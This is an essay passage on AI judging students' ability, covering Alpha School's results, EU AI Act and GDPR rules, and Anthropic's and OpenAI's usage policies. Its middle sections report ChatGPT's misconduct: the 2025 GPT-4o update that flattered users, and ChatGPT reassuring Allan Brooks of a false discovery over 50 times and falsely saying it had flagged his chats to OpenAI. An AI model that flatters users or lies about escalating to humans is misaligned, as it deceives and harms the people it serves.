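Even strong scores may reflect which children attend Alpha more than what the software does for them. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop MAP, warns in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that nobody can use its reports to attribute results to a particular school system. Alpha hasn't released the underlying data, and the Stanford researcher Victor Lee told Serfaty and colleagues that Alpha refuses to allow independent research. Alpha replied that outside experts who question its results are unfamiliar with its approach, and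 that it employs learning scientists to assess those results.

State tests offer a partial check. The Texas Tribune's *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* (2026) reports preliminary first-year results from a publicly funded Arizona school that uses Alpha's model. Alpha's leaders had predicted that 65% of the school's pupils would be proficient in English and 60% in mathematics, but the results were 28% and 10%.

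Alpha also worked with Texas Preparatory School, a charter school in Austin that the state was already considering closing. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that 50% to 60% of the school's pupils were now passing the state tests. In the published results, the share who passed rose from 19% to 21%, while the share working at grade level fell from 10% to zero.

These figures show that the company's forecasts for Arizona were much too high, and they contradict what its leader said about Texas Preparatory School. They don't establish that the software harmed anyone, because the pupils may have arrived far behind and nobody has compared them with similar pupils elsewhere.

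The research on similar software is more favourable than Alpha's state test results. Scientific American describes a randomised experiment in a Harvard physics course, in which students who used an AI tutor had median learning gains more than twice those of students in active classroom sessions. The professors had prepared the tutor themselves, and results for Harvard undergraduates may not apply to ten-year-olds. A 2025 review of 28 studies with nearly 5,000 school pupils also found generally positive effects, but the advantage over simpler tutoring programs that didn't use AI was negligible.

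Greg Kestin, who led the Harvard experiment, warns that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge", which they can't apply elsewhere. One Brownsville family's experience may be an example. Jessica Lopez's two daughters met their targets at Alpha on paper, but she withdrew them in 2024 and says she then found they were behind at their new public school. Alpha denies that its model leaves gaps in basic knowledge and says the Brownsville school has since changed completely. One family's account can't settle the matter, but the public school did provide a useful independent check on the software's assessment of the girls.

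Lopez and other parents also told the school that children were staying up late and becoming anxious about their targets. Serfaty and colleagues saw messages and other documents from the time, which are good evidence that parents raised these concerns. Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. In *My Visit to Alpha School, Part 3*, Wexler describes a screen at the Austin campus that ranked pupils by the points they had earned in the apps. Guides told her that the ranking reflected effort, because all pupils worked at their own level, but a child at the bottom might take it as a measure of ability.

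Better evidence may come from public schools, which can't choose their pupils the way private schools can. More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use Alpha's platform. Texas has also admitted most of Alpha's private campuses in the state to a programme that helps families pay school fees. To qualify, a school must give an annual standardised test, but the state doesn't consider the scores.

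### How a chatbot learns to flatter

A learning program at least checks a pupil's answers against the right ones. A chatbot that tells a student she has a gift for writing usually has no such standard, and its training may have biased it toward praise.

Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its responses and adjusting the model to make the kinds that score well more likely. If the score depends partly on users' approval, the model will tend to produce what users approve of, which is often praise. This is one source of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate. A student can click "thumbs up" as soon as she reads that her essay is brilliant, but she may not find out for weeks whether an examiner agrees.

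How much this matters depends on how heavily approval is weighted. Suppose a company scores two responses to a mediocre essay. The frank one gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one gets 0.4 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank response wins by 0.82 to 0.50. If it counts for 60%, the flattering response wins by 0.70 to 0.66.

OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward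 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The Decoder reports that expert testers raised concerns about the model's style before its release, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on other results, which were positive. OpenAI later called this a mistake. The testers were competent to judge the model, but their judgement didn't decide whether OpenAI released it.

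OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it doesn't show how much current chatbots flatter students. Even without a tendency to flatter, a chatbot can give a student a misleading appraisal. It may overrate weak work and underrate excellent work, as the models in the study of three British universities did, or adjust its feedback to a description of the writer, as in the Stanford experiment. If a chatbot classes a talented student as struggling, she could get spelling corrections when she needs a harder question.

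Such feedback could plausibly change how students judge themselves. A student who believes the praise may stop revising, and one who gets only simple corrections may conclude that simple work is all she can do. The GPT-4o episode doesn't show that either has happened. A school could investigate by giving some students chatbot feedback on a practice paper and others feedback from a teacher. It could then ask all of them to predict their exam marks and compare the predictions with the results.

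### Allan Brooks's discovery

The harm is much better documented in the case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times account carried by DT Next, reports that the conversations took 300 hours over 21 days and that Brooks had no history of mental illness.

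Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. If each request had had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting an honest answer, the chance of getting at least one in 50 requests would have been more than 99%. The answers clearly weren't independent, because he was asking the same system each time, in the middle of the story he was asking about.

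In a smaller clue described by Futurism, Brooks once accidentally typed "chromoarithmics" instead of "chronoarithmics", the name he and ChatGPT had given the theory, and the chatbot adopted the new spelling without comment. A mathematician would probably have asked which he meant.

ChatGPT also gave Brooks the impression that a person might step in. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the conversations and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged them to OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*). A user who believes this may reasonably take the company's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

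Brooks found out by describing his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him that the scenario showed what a language model can produce. Gemini may have been more sceptical because it hadn't taken part in the 300 hours of conversation, though a fresh conversation with ChatGPT might have helped too. Longreads (2025) quotes Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, as saying that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that what they are saying has become absurd. Anthropic has tried to make Claude treat users' theories more critically.

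Asking a second chatbot is an easy check, but it is useful mainly when the two disagree. Chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, so if Gemini had agreed with ChatGPT, that would have been weak evidence that Brooks was right. Gemini disagreed, which gave him a reason to doubt ChatGPT that he hadn't managed to get from ChatGPT itself.

The base rate also made his claim very unlikely to be true. If one in a million such claims is a real breakthrough, and a judge recognises every real one but wrongly confirms 1% of the others, the judge will confirm about 10,000 false discoveries for each true one. Judging extraordinary talent therefore requires a test that almost nobody passes by mistake, such as having specialists try to refute a proof.

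Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, reports that Brooks is suing OpenAI, claiming that its product caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation. The transcript is strong evidence of what ChatGPT told him, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI is legally responsible for the consequences. His case also can't show how common such experiences are, particularly among students who use chatbots for an hour of homework.

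### What a mentor can add

A mentor who wanted to know whether Brooks had mathematical talent could have given him a problem he hadn't chosen, watched him try to solve it, and given him a harder one if he succeeded. She would also have known how his attempts compared with those of other people who had studied for as long. Because he could have failed, this would have been a much better test than asking him to explain his theory again.

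Software can supply part of this. Alpha's program gives pupils harder questions, compares them with pupils across the country through MAP, and keeps a more detailed record than any teacher could. A chatbot usually has less evidence, because it relies on what the student chose to type and may have nothing from her classmates. Remembering more about her won't necessarily make it more accurate. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory feature made the sycophancy in the 2025 update worse.

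Mentors can flatter too, especially if a family is paying them. Their advantage comes from setting harder problems and comparing the student's work with that of others, so a mentor who does neither may be no better than a chatbot. A student without a mentor can get some of the same benefit by entering a competition, taking a past exam without help, or giving a chatbot her essay and a stranger's without saying which is hers.

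A mentor also needs some power to act on what she sees. *The ‘Houston Miracle’ Shell Game*, a Texas Observer opinion article critical of the city's school district, describes Aubrie, a girl whose algebra teacher recognised her talent on the first day of high school and moved her to a more advanced class, where she thrived. Two years later, the district moved her and nearly 2,000 others from Algebra II to a remedial course. Her counsellor said she couldn't reverse the move, and Aubrie got back in only after a state senator offered to intervene. A district policy caused this, not software, but a program that staff can't overrule could leave a pupil in the same position. Houston is now piloting Alpha's software in two schools.

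### How a teacher could correct an appraisal

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced tutoring modes for their chatbots, meant to guide students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. At launch, students could turn off OpenAI's version, study mode, in the middle of a conversation. These modes don't by themselves let a teacher see or correct what the chatbot has said about a student's ability.

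To correct software's assessment of a student, a teacher would need to see it together with the work behind it. Her correction would also need to affect what the student sees next. If a chatbot has told a boy that his flawed proof is correct, a note in the teacher's records won't help him unless he also learns that the verdict was wrong and the chatbot stops relying on it.

Learning programs make this easier because their appraisal is a number. A teacher who has watched a girl add fractions on paper could replace an estimate of 8% with 90%. The program would then skip most of the practice it had planned, but her later answers could still correct the teacher's estimate. With the same slip and guess rates as before, one wrong answer would lower it to about 53%, and the program would start giving her questions again.

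## What do laws and AI companies' own rules require?

A teacher can correct software's estimate of what a pupil has mastered only if the software allows it and her school has made that her job. From December 2027, EU law will require both conditions to be met for many of the systems that schools and universities use to assess people. Anthropic and OpenAI also require human review of some educational decisions, and their policies bind customers even in countries that have no such law.

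### Four uses of AI in education

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. A *high-risk system* is one whose purpose brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists these purposes, and its third point covers education and vocational training at all levels. It names four uses:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to institutions
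- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Evaluating learning outcomes is probably the broadest of these. On a plain reading, it covers both essay-marking software and a learning program that uses a pupil's answers to decide what he should study next.

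The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A school is normally a deployer, but according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), an organisation can take on a provider's duties, for example by creating an AI agent for a high-risk purpose or putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system. A European university whose lecturer built his own grading assistant, as the engineering teacher Steven Swanson did, might therefore have far more duties than one that bought a finished product.

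### What the person in charge must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system and, in any particular case, to decide not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A marking program whose grades people couldn't change would fail this last requirement.

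Article 14 also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not prevent it.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act doesn't mention time, which reviewers of marking tend to lack most, although a court could reasonably count it as part of "support". It also doesn't expressly require a reviewer to read the student's work.

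Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A university could arguably comply by telling a student that the system proposed a mark of 52, that a lecturer approved it, and which criteria she failed to meet, even if the university could not explain how the system arrived at 52. A student whose mark is too high has no reason to ask for an explanation.

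### Why the duties start in December 2027

The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The date moved partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one, on quality management, so a company designing a marking system had no official standard for adequate human oversight.

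Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. A private school could therefore install a marking system in 2027 and use it for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. Public authorities, which would include many state schools, have a separate deadline, and Mondaq considers it unclear whether the amendment delays that too.

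### A human in the loop doesn't change the category

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a software company can't avoid the high-risk category by stating that a teacher makes the final decision. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the draft as quoted by Data Protection Report. The Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, that systems in the category still need human involvement to comply with the rules.

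This approach avoids part of the problem Ben Green identified, in which an agency justifies a bad system by promising that somebody will check it. Under the draft, a provider that makes this promise must still meet its other duties, such as testing the system and documenting how it works.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that human involvement can matter when a provider tests whether one of these conditions applies. The provider must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market. A system that profiles people, which roughly means using their personal data to evaluate something about them, cannot be exempt.

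The Commission gives examples of how it would apply these rules in *Education and vocational training*. A system that proposes grades for tests counting towards a final evaluation is high-risk. So is a tool that recommends whether an incoming student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. A calculator that averages a student's existing grades is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that looks for unusual patterns in a teacher's past marking is also exempt if a person investigates what it flags. An exam board that used AI only to find examiners whose marking had drifted would probably be exempt too, on the same condition.

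Some of the examples are harder to defend. In one, a person supervising an online test suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to "confirm or deny" the suspicion. The Commission treats this as improving the result of a completed human activity, so the system is exempt. But a supervisor who only suspects cheating has hardly completed an assessment. If she was unsure, a report that the student's typing was consistent with cheating could settle the matter, and the evidence on anchoring gives little reason to expect her to judge independently.

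The examples also seem to treat fewer learning programs as high-risk than the Act does. A learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide end-of-period grades. A program that sets the pace and content of lessons for pupils with dyslexia or autism is out of scope because nobody intends it to determine grades or assess learning. Yet the Act expressly includes evaluations that "steer the learning process". A program like Cognitive Tutor does that when it holds a pupil back for more practice, even if his teacher never looks at the estimate. The Commission should say clearly whether such a program is high-risk.

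AI detectors may fall outside the high-risk category. The draft excludes software that compares homework with a database of existing texts, because it checks unsupervised work rather than monitoring a test. The example concerns plagiarism, but the same reasoning would apply to a detector that a university runs on take-home essays. If so, the kind of software behind thousands of accusations at Australian Catholic University would be subject to fewer duties in Europe than a camera used to monitor students in an exam hall. A student could still argue that a detector evaluates learning outcomes if its score leads directly to a mark of zero.

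The general principles section of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the EU's AI Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in autumn 2026.

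### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Students in the EU already have some protection under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, its Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give her side, and to contest the result.

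Article 22 can apply whether or not the software counts as AI. This could matter for a model like the one that set England's A-level grades in 2020, which applied fixed calculations and so might not meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to apply. In 2020, teachers ranked students and a formula turned the rankings into grades, so people contributed to every grade but did not decide any of them. An organisation can also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Adding a person can therefore remove Article 22's protection, but it does not change the system's category under the AI Act.

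The Court of Justice made this harder to do in December 2023, in a case about a lender that had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have got no explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA would have said that it hadn't decided anything.

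Suppose a university buys a score for each of its 1,000 applicants, and an admissions tutor departs from the software's recommendation in only 20 cases. If she never opened the other 980 files, the reasoning in SCHUFA plausibly means that the score itself is the decision and that the company that calculated it is answerable under Article 22 of the GDPR. But if she read all 1,000 files and agreed with the software 980 times, the decisions are hers. The rate of agreement is the same either way, so a court would need evidence of how she worked. SCHUFA was about credit, so applying it to admissions or marks is an inference.

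The UK has since replaced Article 22 in its own law with rules that permit more automated decisions, though people can still contest a decision and ask for human intervention. The ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement come from its draft guidance on the new rules.

In the United States, California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions that mention admission to academic programmes, credentials such as degrees, and suspension and expulsion. Companies that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply when a person is properly involved, meaning that she knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are a good short definition of authority to overrule. But California's privacy law covers only for-profit businesses, so it excludes public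 schools and most universities. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered decisions about educational enrolment and opportunity, but postponed it in 2025.

### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic's rules are more specific about education than OpenAI's. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that takes effect on 12 November 2026, a date confirmed by the law firm Marks & Clerk in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), lists eleven areas in which an AI recommendation is high-risk. Under education and credentials, it includes:

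- decisions about which applicants to admit, including any ranking of them
- marks for exams and other assessments that decide whether someone gets a place, graduates or qualifies for a licence or certificate, except for multiple-choice tests
- decisions to give, refuse or withdraw a professional licence or certificate
- findings of academic misconduct, and decisions to suspend or expel a student

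In these cases, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The person affected by the decision must also be told clearly that AI was involved.

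The policy used to be weaker in some respects. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, covered testing companies that ran exams for admissions, language proficiency or professional certification. It required a qualified professional to review a decision before it was final, but didn't explicitly require that the professional be able to change it. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the requirements applied only when people outside the business saw the output, not to dealings between businesses.

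The 2026 text has no such limit and applies the requirements to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. It also adds misconduct findings and exams that determine graduation. As written, it covers a lecturer who asks Claude to mark a final-year thesis, if that mark determines whether the student graduates.

Anthropic lets customers skip human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. The exemption doesn't cover education, so a person at the university has to review Claude's recommendations to admit applicants as well as its recommendations to reject them.

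The policy doesn't give a reason, but there is a good one. An insurer that pays one person's claim can usually still pay another's, but if a university with 100 places wrongly admits ten applicants on the software's advice, ten better applicants lose their places. Wrongly licensing a professional can also harm the people who rely on them.

### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and education is one of those areas. An action counts as high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". Actions include decisions, transactions and submissions.

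The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), already prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in areas including education. The new wording is wider because it also covers steps that lead up to a decision or carry it out. If an AI agent automatically sent rejection letters, a university could no longer defend this by arguing that the letters were not themselves decisions. OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage Policies* describes the change as a clarification and says the previous version remains in effect until 20 November.

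OpenAI's rule may cover more decisions than Anthropic's because it doesn't list particular ones, but it is much vaguer about the review. This clause doesn't specify who the reviewer should be, what they should look at, or whether they must be able to change the result. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the student that AI was involved. An administrator who approved 300 results without opening an essay might comply with the policy's wording, though surely not its purpose.

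OpenAI also prohibits classifying people by their "personal traits", which, read literally, could cover a program that labels children as gifted. But the policy's examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes, so OpenAI probably didn't have marks or placement tests in mind.

Both companies restrict software that infers emotions, and the EU has banned it in education since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. If Caltech used software to score the joy its reviewers look for in applicants' interviews, the system would be illegal in the EU and would appear to break both companies' policies.

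### Judgements that the rules leave out

The table applies the three sets of rules to some common cases. The entries are interpretations of the texts, and a regulator or the companies might read them differently.

| Use of AI | EU AI Act, on the Commission's draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | High-risk | Review and disclosure | Review |
| Marking essays in a final exam | High-risk | Review and disclosure, if the exam determines graduation or admission | Review |
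| Marking coursework that counts towards a grade | High-risk | Probably no requirement | Depends on the stakes |
| Choosing pupils for an advanced class | High-risk | Unclear | Probably review |
| Finding a student guilty of cheating on an essay | Unclear | Review and disclosure | Review |
| Telling a student in conversation that she is gifted | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

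Ordinary coursework is the largest gap in Anthropic's policy. One essay worth 5% of a course rarely determines whether a student graduates, so the requirements probably don't apply to it. But her coursework marks together can largely determine her degree. If Claude marked every piece a little too low, she could miss a first without any single mark having required review. Judging by Anthropic's own records, educators who use Claude for grading often hand over most of the task, so this gap may matter more in practice than the rules on final exams.

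Anthropic's policy may not cover placement. It mentions "applicants", but a school that screens every seven-year-old for a gifted programme, as the Florida district did, has none. A pupil the software misses might therefore have no claim to a human review under the policy. The Commission's draft covers placement better because it includes tools that assess students' abilities to decide which course level suits them.

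Anthropic's exception for multiple-choice tests is reasonable for marking, because the software has nothing to judge if a person has written the answer key. But a wrong answer in the key, or an illogical question like those 404 Media reported at Alpha School, would affect every student who took the test. The exception doesn't distinguish between a key that an examiner has checked and one that Claude wrote.

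Anthropic also exempts internal summaries and analysis from its requirements if they are not the final recommendation. An admissions office could therefore have Claude summarise 5,000 applications for its staff without meeting those requirements. The officers would make every decision, but if a summary omitted the unusual project that made an applicant stand out, they would have no reason to open her file. A cautious university would have someone compare a random sample of complete applications with their summaries.

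Nearly all of these laws and rules leave out informal verdicts on talent. When a chatbot tells a student that she has no gift for mathematics, no institution has made a decision that she could ask to have reviewed or explained, or could contest. The Commission's draft likewise excludes tools that students use by themselves, such as one that recommends courses based on their interests. Having a teacher approve every chatbot comment would be impractical, and most students wouldn't want it. But a false judgement of ability can go uncorrected the longest in these informal exchanges, as one did for three weeks with Allan Brooks.

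### How anyone checks

Under the AI Act, providers of AI systems for education assess their own compliance before selling them, without an outside inspector. National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a state university may face a smaller fine than the company that sold it the software, or no fine.

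Anthropic says that its Safeguards Team monitors how customers use its products, and that it may warn, limit, suspend or cut off those who break the policy. OpenAI also monitors use, and lets customers appeal its decisions. The companies can plausibly detect that a customer is using a model to rank applicants, but not easily whether an admissions officer read the applications before she sent the offers, because that happens outside the software. Neither policy requires customers to submit evidence of human review.

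Students could report some breaches, but they would need to know whom to tell. Anthropic's disclosure rule doesn't require a customer to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. A student who learns only that "AI was used" can't tell which company's policy applied to her mark, or whether any did. If her school ran an openly available model on its own computers, neither company's policy would bind the school.

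OpenAI can also exempt particular partners from some restrictions case by case, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Neither policy mentions or rules out exceptions for schools or education departments.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. Well-designed logs could provide evidence of whether a teacher opened an essay before she approved its mark, how long she had it open, and how often she changed the result. But six months may be too short if a student receives her marks in July and her appeal doesn't reach an outside body until the following spring.

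## Who should have the last word?

Laws and company policies require that a person be able to change some of an AI system's verdicts, but they don't settle whether someone who disagrees with a verdict should change it. Suppose a primary school is deciding whether a ten-year-old joins an advanced mathematics class. Her teacher thinks she is ready, but her score on a placement test is too low. The school could follow the teacher or the test, divide the decision among several judges, or let the girl show what she can do on something new.

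### The teacher who knows the learner

The case for giving teachers the last word starts with the value judgments that teaching involves. Biesta (2015), in *How does a competent teacher become a good teacher?*, argues that good teaching requires judging what is desirable "in this concrete situation with these concrete students", though he was writing about teacher training, not AI. In his account, education gives students knowledge and skills, introduces them to traditions and ways of doing things, and affects what kind of person each becomes. These purposes can conflict. For example, constant pressure to perform may raise a student's marks but make her less independent. Somebody has to decide how much of one purpose to give up for another, and research can't settle this because it is a question of values.

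Teachers who refuse to automate marking also say that reading the work is how they get to know their students. *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (Edutopia, 2026) is by a teacher who uses AI for illustrations and vocabulary lists but has promised students never to evaluate their writing with it. Reading thousands of essays over 20 years taught this teacher how students think. Winstone, a university teacher quoted in Rowsell's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*, likewise uses assessment to find out where her students are struggling. Watkins, in *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, thinks no guardrails can fix AI grading, because it "cedes human judgment to a machine-based process".

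A teacher can also answer for what she says. The philosophers Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *Bullshit universities* that telling somebody something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. Software can't be responsible for anything, so on their view a chatbot can't tell a student that she is talented. Its output can still be evidence of talent, just as wet umbrellas are evidence of rain. Even readers who reject this theory can accept that a student can ask her teacher to defend a verdict and hold the teacher to the answer.

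The main objection is that a teacher can know a learner and still misjudge her. Teachers have favourites, and universal screening in Florida found able children whom the adults around them had overlooked. Biesta's argument gives the teacher a strong claim to decide what the girl should do next. But whether the girl can already solve equations is a question of fact, and a teacher can be wrong about it however wisely she weighs the purposes of education.

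Wheeler (2025), in *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement*, concedes that human judgement can be biased and inconsistent, but argues that people can make it accountable "through dialogue, revision, and professional reflection". This is a good answer when a student disputes a mark, because there is a decision to discuss, but a much weaker one when a teacher has never thought of putting a child forward.

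### The validated instrument

A validated instrument is a test or scoring system that somebody has checked against the ability it is meant to measure. It applies the same standard to every child, including those whose parents never speak to the teacher. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) makes a case for relying on such systems in American government decisions, such as those about welfare and bail. Much of his reasoning also applies to schools.

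Huq observes that a single mistake doesn't show that a system is unjust. Criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people, because no standard of proof short of certainty would prevent it. He therefore asks whether the system that judged a person was flawed, rather than whether it made an error in her case. Officials who reconsider individual cases may add more errors than they remove, as tutors did when they overruled GPT-4's verdicts on praise. Huq would usually spend the time on testing and repairing the system, because a repair helps everyone the system judges.

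Huq also rejects the complaint that machines decide without reasons. The people who build a system choose its goal and training data, so they settle many of the reasons before it assesses anyone. This makes the reasons harder to change to favour a particular person. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that, at a minimum, meets common industry standards and doesn't rely on flawed training data. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, says more broadly that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

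Huq himself gives the best objection to applying this argument to talent. He considers machine decisions inappropriate where there is too little past data, or "no sound conceptualization of the ultimate result of interest". There is no agreed measure of what a promising ten-year-old should become to calibrate a system against. Huq also excludes decisions with an ethical component, which seem to include the conflicts between purposes that Biesta describes.

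A system can also be accurate on average but wrong about a particular person through no fault of hers. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades. The department may reject a capable applicant who studied something else and then worked in computer science.

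They add that software repeats its mistakes. Suppose an able student applies to five universities, each with a 30% chance of overlooking her. If their admissions officers judge independently, the chance that all five overlook her is about one in 400. If all five use the same software and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 30%.

Teachers have no agreed measure of talent either. This removes an advantage they seemed to have over the instrument, but it is not a reason to prefer the instrument. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human judgement do not in general justify leaving decisions to machines, partly because deciding about people involves special moral and emotional considerations. The case for giving the instrument the last word is strongest on narrower questions that somebody can check, such as whether the girl can add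 fractions.

### A right to a human decision

Some students want a person to judge them, whether or not that person is more accurate than AI. In the grading pilot that Tian and colleagues studied, one teacher asked students whether they would be happy for AI to grade all their work, and they all said no. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a limited right to human judgment, and scholars disagree about whether it is worth having.

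Huq considers four justifications for the right. People might judge more accurately, the person affected might be able to take part and hear reasons, she might deserve treatment as an individual, or human decisions might have wider benefits, such as limiting the state's power. He finds that none supports a general right. On individual treatment, for instance, he notes that software can use detailed facts about one person, while officials often rely on generalisations.

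In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right has failed both to ensure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. But he wants to increase human agency in other ways, by involving people "before, after, and above the loop". In a school, this might mean that teachers help choose the software, students can challenge its results, and someone has the power to withdraw it.

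Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* attributes part of the problem to Article 22's lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI grading of legal answers, applies the SCHUFA ruling's reasoning to exams and warns that an examiner who simply adopts a model's grade risks making a solely automated decision.

Huq's alternative also has a weakness, because a student can't check whether a system is well calibrated and has to trust whoever audits it. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, argues that the public wouldn't trust even a technically perfect marking system if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible when something went wrong.

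Cen and Raghavan propose a middle course between requiring a human decision for everyone and requiring one for no one. Under their right to be an exception, a cursory look is enough if the risk of harm is low. If the risk is high, the decision-maker should presume that the rule doesn't fit this person, and act against the person only when she is sufficiently confident that it does. Cen and Raghavan cite a 1976 ruling in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because such a serious and irrevocable punishment required consideration of the individual.

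### How confident is confident enough?

The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that refusing a learner who has the ability costs *B*, confirming one who lacks it costs *C*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that she has the ability, the average costs are:

refusing: p × B

confirming: (1 − p) × C

Confirming is cheaper when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

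p > C / (B + C)

If wrongly refusing a child is four times as bad as wrongly confirming one (B = 4, C = 1), the threshold is 1/5. The school should then give her a place if the chance that she has the ability is more than 20%, even if she probably lacks it.

The threshold can matter more than the accuracy of the test. In the earlier example of 1,000 learners, the test flagged 135, of whom 40 were exceptional, so each flagged learner had about a 30% chance of being exceptional. With B = 4 and C = 1, the school should admit all the flagged learners. Its errors, 95 undeserved places and ten missed learners, would have a weighted total of 135, compared with 200 if it admitted nobody. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the school would do better to admit nobody on the strength of this test, because it would make 50 errors instead of 105.

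A place in an enrichment class fits the first set of numbers fairly well. A child who can't keep up loses some time and perhaps some confidence, but she can go back to her old class. A surgical licence is very different, because a wrong confirmation endangers patients, and revoking the licence later doesn't undo their injuries. If wrongly confirming a surgeon is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the examiners should be more than 99% sure before they license her.

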